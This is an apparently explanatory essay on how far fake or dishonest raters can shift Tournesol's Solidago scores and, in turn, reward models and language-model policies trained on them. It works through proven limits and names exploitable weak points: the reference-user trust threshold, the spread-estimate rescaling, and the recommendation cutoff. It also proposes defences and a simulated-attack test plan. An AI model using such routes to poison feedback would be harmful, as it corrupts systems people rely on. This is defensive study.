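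On a video that no trusted person has compared, untrusted accounts get 2 votes in total, however many of them there are. They can raise its score to at most 0.2, which Solidago displays as 19.6. Tournesol recommends a video only if its displayed score is at least 20, so untrusted accounts alone can't get it recommended. A fully trusted attacker who joins them brings the total to 3.1 votes, which would be enough for a displayed score of 30 at full force, or about 8 if upward votes had a quarter of their force.

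### What has to stay fixed

Multiplying the limits is valid only if the scaling stage gives the same output before and after the attack. Otherwise, the attacker can move the result without adding many votes, by changing the scores that other people's votes support. We also have to count every change in voting rights, including votes that honest people lose.

Mehestan has a proof that covers both scaling and aggregation. Allouah and colleagues add up every route by which one voter can influence an item's score, and run each robust average and median at L/7 so that the total comes to L:

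| Route | Largest effect |
|---|---|
| She changes the scale of other people's scores | L/7 |
| The changed scales alter how far the algorithm shifts people's scores | 4L/7 |
| She affects those shifts directly | L/7 |
| She votes on the item | L/7 |

The second effect is the largest because each shift depends on the difference between two people's scores. Both scores may have moved by L/7, and the robust average can double the combined change.

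This guarantee requires more votes. For a total limit L of 0.1, the final median has to use a limit of L/7, or about 0.014, so an agreed score of 1 requires 70 votes instead of 10. The theorem also gives the number of voters Mehestan needs to be certain of recovering scores that everyone agrees on, which is about 1,280 per item if those scores are the whole numbers from 1 to 5. We think the proof needs about 9,000 voters in total, because it doesn't seem to account for the averages also using a limit of L/7.

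Solidago doesn't inherit Mehestan's guarantee. To save computing time, Tournesol selects up to 100 reference users, the most active people with a trust of at least 0.1, and fits everyone else's scale to theirs. Allouah and colleagues warn that such methods usually aren't Lipschitz resilient, because the result can jump when the reference group changes. Raising an account's trust from 0.099 to 0.1 is enough to make it eligible for the group. The ten fake accounts in the vouching example each have a trust of 0.11, so they would qualify if they made enough comparisons.

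Solidago then divides all scores by a robust estimate of their spread. If an attacker can halve this estimate, everyone's scores double. Hoang and colleagues describe this step as giving each user's scores the same total weight, and they don't mention trust. If the software follows that description, thousands of fake accounts that have little weight in the vote could still have a large effect on the estimate.

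Hoang and colleagues say they prove no end-to-end guarantee and list one as future work. The combined limits in our table therefore apply only when scaling is fixed, and they don't cover everything an attacker could do to Tournesol.

### Resilience and accuracy in simulations

Hoang and colleagues simulated the whole scoring pipeline with 30 users and 50 items. They varied the share of trustworthy users from 1% to 100%. These users had similar but not identical tastes, and the rest scored items in opposition to that shared taste. They tried four values of L (0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3), ran each setting with 100 random seeds, and measured how closely the final scores correlated with the true ones.

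With a small L, the correlation stayed positive even when most users were untrustworthy. When most users were trustworthy, a larger L gave more accurate scores. A small L keeps scores near zero until many people have voted, which protects against liars but also discards information from honest users.

A second simulation showed the same trade-off at the scaling stage. Some users preferred to compare good videos, which distorted their scales. When the researchers made the scaling stage very resistant to influence, it hardly corrected the distortion.

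The first simulation gives little evidence about trust, because every liar's trust was zero. An account can gain trust only through a chain of vouches from a verified user. All the verified users were trustworthy, and trustworthy and untrustworthy users each vouched only for their own group. The simulation therefore didn't test what happens when a trusted person vouches for fake accounts. It also used the regularized median instead of Tournesol's quantile.

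Allouah and colleagues tested Mehestan separately with 150 voters and 300 items. The malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item, while each honest voter scored about 8% of the items. Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it protected much better against malicious voters than setting no limit. But when honest voters had scored very few items, Mehestan did worse than rescaling each person's scores separately, because too few pairs of voters had items in common.

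### Adding a policy

Solidago outputs a set of scores, which Hoang and colleagues suggest could help train language models. Such training would add a policy stage, which can magnify any errors left in the scores.

We assume that training finds the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength τ. As before, this policy gives answer y the probability

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose false feedback changes every reward by at most ε:

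1. The term exp(r(y)/τ) changes by a factor of at most exp(ε/τ).
2. Z is a weighted sum of such terms, so it changes by at most the same factor.
3. In the worst case, the first rises while Z falls, so the probability changes by a factor of at most exp(2ε/τ).

| Largest change in any reward | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.22 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 million | 4.1 |

The factor also applies to any group of answers. If harmful answers had a total probability of 1 in 10,000, a factor of 7.4 would raise it to at most 7.4 in 10,000. The last row uses the shift that untrusted accounts could cause when there are 50 trusted people. With τ = 0.1, the limit is too large to be a useful guarantee.

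A developer could reduce that factor to 2 by raising τ to about 2, but then an honest difference of 1 between two answers would change their odds by a factor of only 1.6, so the policy would hardly respond to what people want. Lowering L instead has a similar drawback. To get a factor of 2 with τ = 0.1, L would have to be about 0.005, and 50 people who agreed completely could raise an answer's score to only 0.25.

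A policy that always picks the top-scored answer has no such limit. If A scores 0.501 and B scores 0.500, a change of 0.002 in either score can take A's probability from 1 to 0. Tournesol's recommendation threshold has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a tiny change can raise a video's score from 19.9 to 20.

This calculation needs the largest change in any reward, including the rewards of answers that nobody has labelled. A small average change isn't enough. Hoang points out that an algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time still makes thousands of errors if it makes billions of decisions a day, and that attackers can seek out the cases it gets wrong. Real training only approximates the ideal policy, so a developer has to measure the remaining error separately.

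### Reward models without a useful constant

The proof for the regularized median relies on the spring resisting more the further the result moves. A penalty on large weights gives a linear reward model a similar guarantee. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n labels plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weights, and each answer's features have length at most 1. Flipping one label then moves the weights by at most 2/(λn). With 10,000 labels and λ = 0.01, the weights move by at most 0.02, and the difference in reward between any two answers changes by at most 0.04.

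This argument fails in several places for a neural reward model. The loss can have many minima, so a small change in the data may lead training to a quite different solution. We can instead bound how much each training step can enlarge the difference, but these bounds multiply. If each step can enlarge it by 0.1%, then 10,000 steps can enlarge it by a factor of about 22,000. Bounds also multiply across the network's layers when we convert a difference in weights into a difference in rewards. The resulting bound is usually far larger than any reward the model gives.

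Solidago avoids part of this problem because a person's comparisons directly affect only the videos she compared, while a label used to train a neural model also affects answers nobody labelled. The corruption-robust guarantees for RLHF described earlier don't help with this problem because they assume linear rewards.

### Differential privacy

One way to get a constant that limits each person's influence on a neural network is to train the network with differential privacy. A training method is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of exp(c), where the developer chooses c. A common weaker version also allows a small probability of failure. In practice, the developer caps how much each person's data can alter a training step and adds random noise. Limiting a person's influence also protects her privacy, because it limits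 what anyone can learn about her data from the result.

Suppose honest training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model with some harmful behaviour. With c = 0.1, one liar can raise this to at most 1.1 in 1,000. Ten liars can raise it to at most 2.7 in 1,000, because their factors multiply. For a hundred liars the factor is about 22,000, which puts the upper bound on the probability above 1, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk. The developer therefore still needs a trust stage to limit the number of fake accounts.

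The guarantee also carries over to later stages. Policy training can't increase a liar's influence on these probabilities unless it uses her data again, as it would if the developer reused prompts she wrote.

Allouah and colleagues note that a developer can make any Lipschitz-resilient rule differentially private by adding noise in proportion to L. This noise can be large. With L = 0.1 and c = 0.1, the noise added to a single score has an average size of 1, which is larger than many of the scores. Differential privacy also limits the influence of ten sincere people with an unusual need as much as that of ten liars, because it can't distinguish between the two groups.

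### Training on separate groups of people

Another approach is to divide people into groups, train a separate reward model on each group's labels and combine the models' scores. All of a person's labels go to the same group, so one liar can corrupt only one model.

Suppose there are 100 groups, and the developer combines their scores with a regularized median with L = 0.01. If a liar replaces one model's honest scores with any others, that counts as two changes, so each combined score moves by at most 0.02. With τ = 0.1, the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most exp(0.4), or 1.49. Five liars in different groups can change it by a factor of at most 7.4. If all 100 models strongly prefer A to a neutral answer that scores zero, A's combined score is 1, and its odds against that answer rise by a factor of about 22,000. The policy can therefore still respond strongly to wishes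 that most people share.

This limit covers the pipeline from people's labels to an ideal policy, and it holds however badly a corrupted network behaves, because the developer treats each network as a single voter. The models must also have a common scale, or an attacker could use the scaling stage to affect other groups. To set that scale, the developer can subtract each model's score for a fixed reference answer from its scores for other answers to the same prompt. Rescaling each model separately is safer here than on Tournesol, because every model can score every answer.

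The main drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the people, so it may miss subtle preferences. Training 100 models also takes more work than training one. The guarantee depends on the number of liars, not their share. Fifty-one liars could corrupt a majority of the models even among a million honest people, unless the developer uses more groups as the project grows.

### Testing the whole pipeline

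Proofs give an upper limit on the damage from false reports, but that limit may be far above what any attacker can achieve. A developer can measure the damage from particular attacks by adding false reporters to a copy of the system and running every stage.

Simulated false reporters should enter the pipeline where real ones would, by opening accounts, seeking vouches and labeling comparisons. A test that inserts flipped labels just before reward training skips the trust and voting stages, so it can't measure how well they work. Some of the simulated reporters should be careless, some should exaggerate, and others should collude on one subject. The developer should also give some of them trust, which the Solidago simulation did not do.

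Before adding liars, the developer should train the system several times on honest data with different random seeds. If the rate of a behaviour varies between 1% and 3% across honest runs, a rate of 3% in a single run with liars is weak evidence that they caused damage.

The test should vary the number of liars separately from their share, since studies of language models suggest that the number can matter more. Three settings are enough for a first look:

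| Honest people | Liars | Share of liars |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 10 | 1% |
| 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 1% |

If the lies do equal damage in the first two settings, the number of liars matters. If they do equal damage in the first and third but less in the second, the share of liars matters. The Solidago simulation always had 30 users, so it can't separate the effect of number from that of share. The added honest people should give feedback on the subject under attack, because unrelated feedback may not dilute the lies.

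The developer can then switch the stages off one at a time to find out what each contributes. Switching a stage off means replacing it with something simpler:

| Stage | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Trust | Every account gets a trust of 1 |
| Voting rights | Each account votes with its trust, without extra votes |
| Scaling | The system uses people's raw scores |
| Aggregation | The system takes the mean |
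| Policy penalty | Training uses a τ ten times smaller |

Removing one stage at a time can be misleading if two stages stop the same attack. Suppose the trust stage and the aggregation stage can each block the same group of fake accounts. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the developer might conclude that neither matters. She should therefore also remove stages in pairs. With five stages, this makes 16 versions of the pipeline, including the full one, and running each with five random seeds makes 80 runs. Tournesol's scoring takes about 40 minutes per run, so all the runs would take a little over two days on its server, plus the time for policy training. For a large language model, the developer could test every version on a small model and repeat only those with the most worrying results at full size.

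The simulated attacker should adapt to each version of the pipeline. An attack designed for the mean may fail against a median, while another attack with the same number of accounts succeeds. If the developer tests only the first, she will overestimate how much protection the median provides.

Each run should measure the behaviour the attacker wants, general quality, and results for separate groups of users. It should also include sincere people with unusual preferences, so the developer can compare how much influence they and the liars each lose.

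If an attack fails in all 100 test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and an untested attack might succeed much more often. The developer should therefore report the test result beside the proven limit. For a video with 50 trusted voters, she might report that the best simulated attack by untrusted accounts moved the score by 0.2, and that the proven limit is 0.7 if scaling stays fixed and the accounts displace no honest votes. Under those conditions, the worst possible shift is between 0.2 and 0.7.
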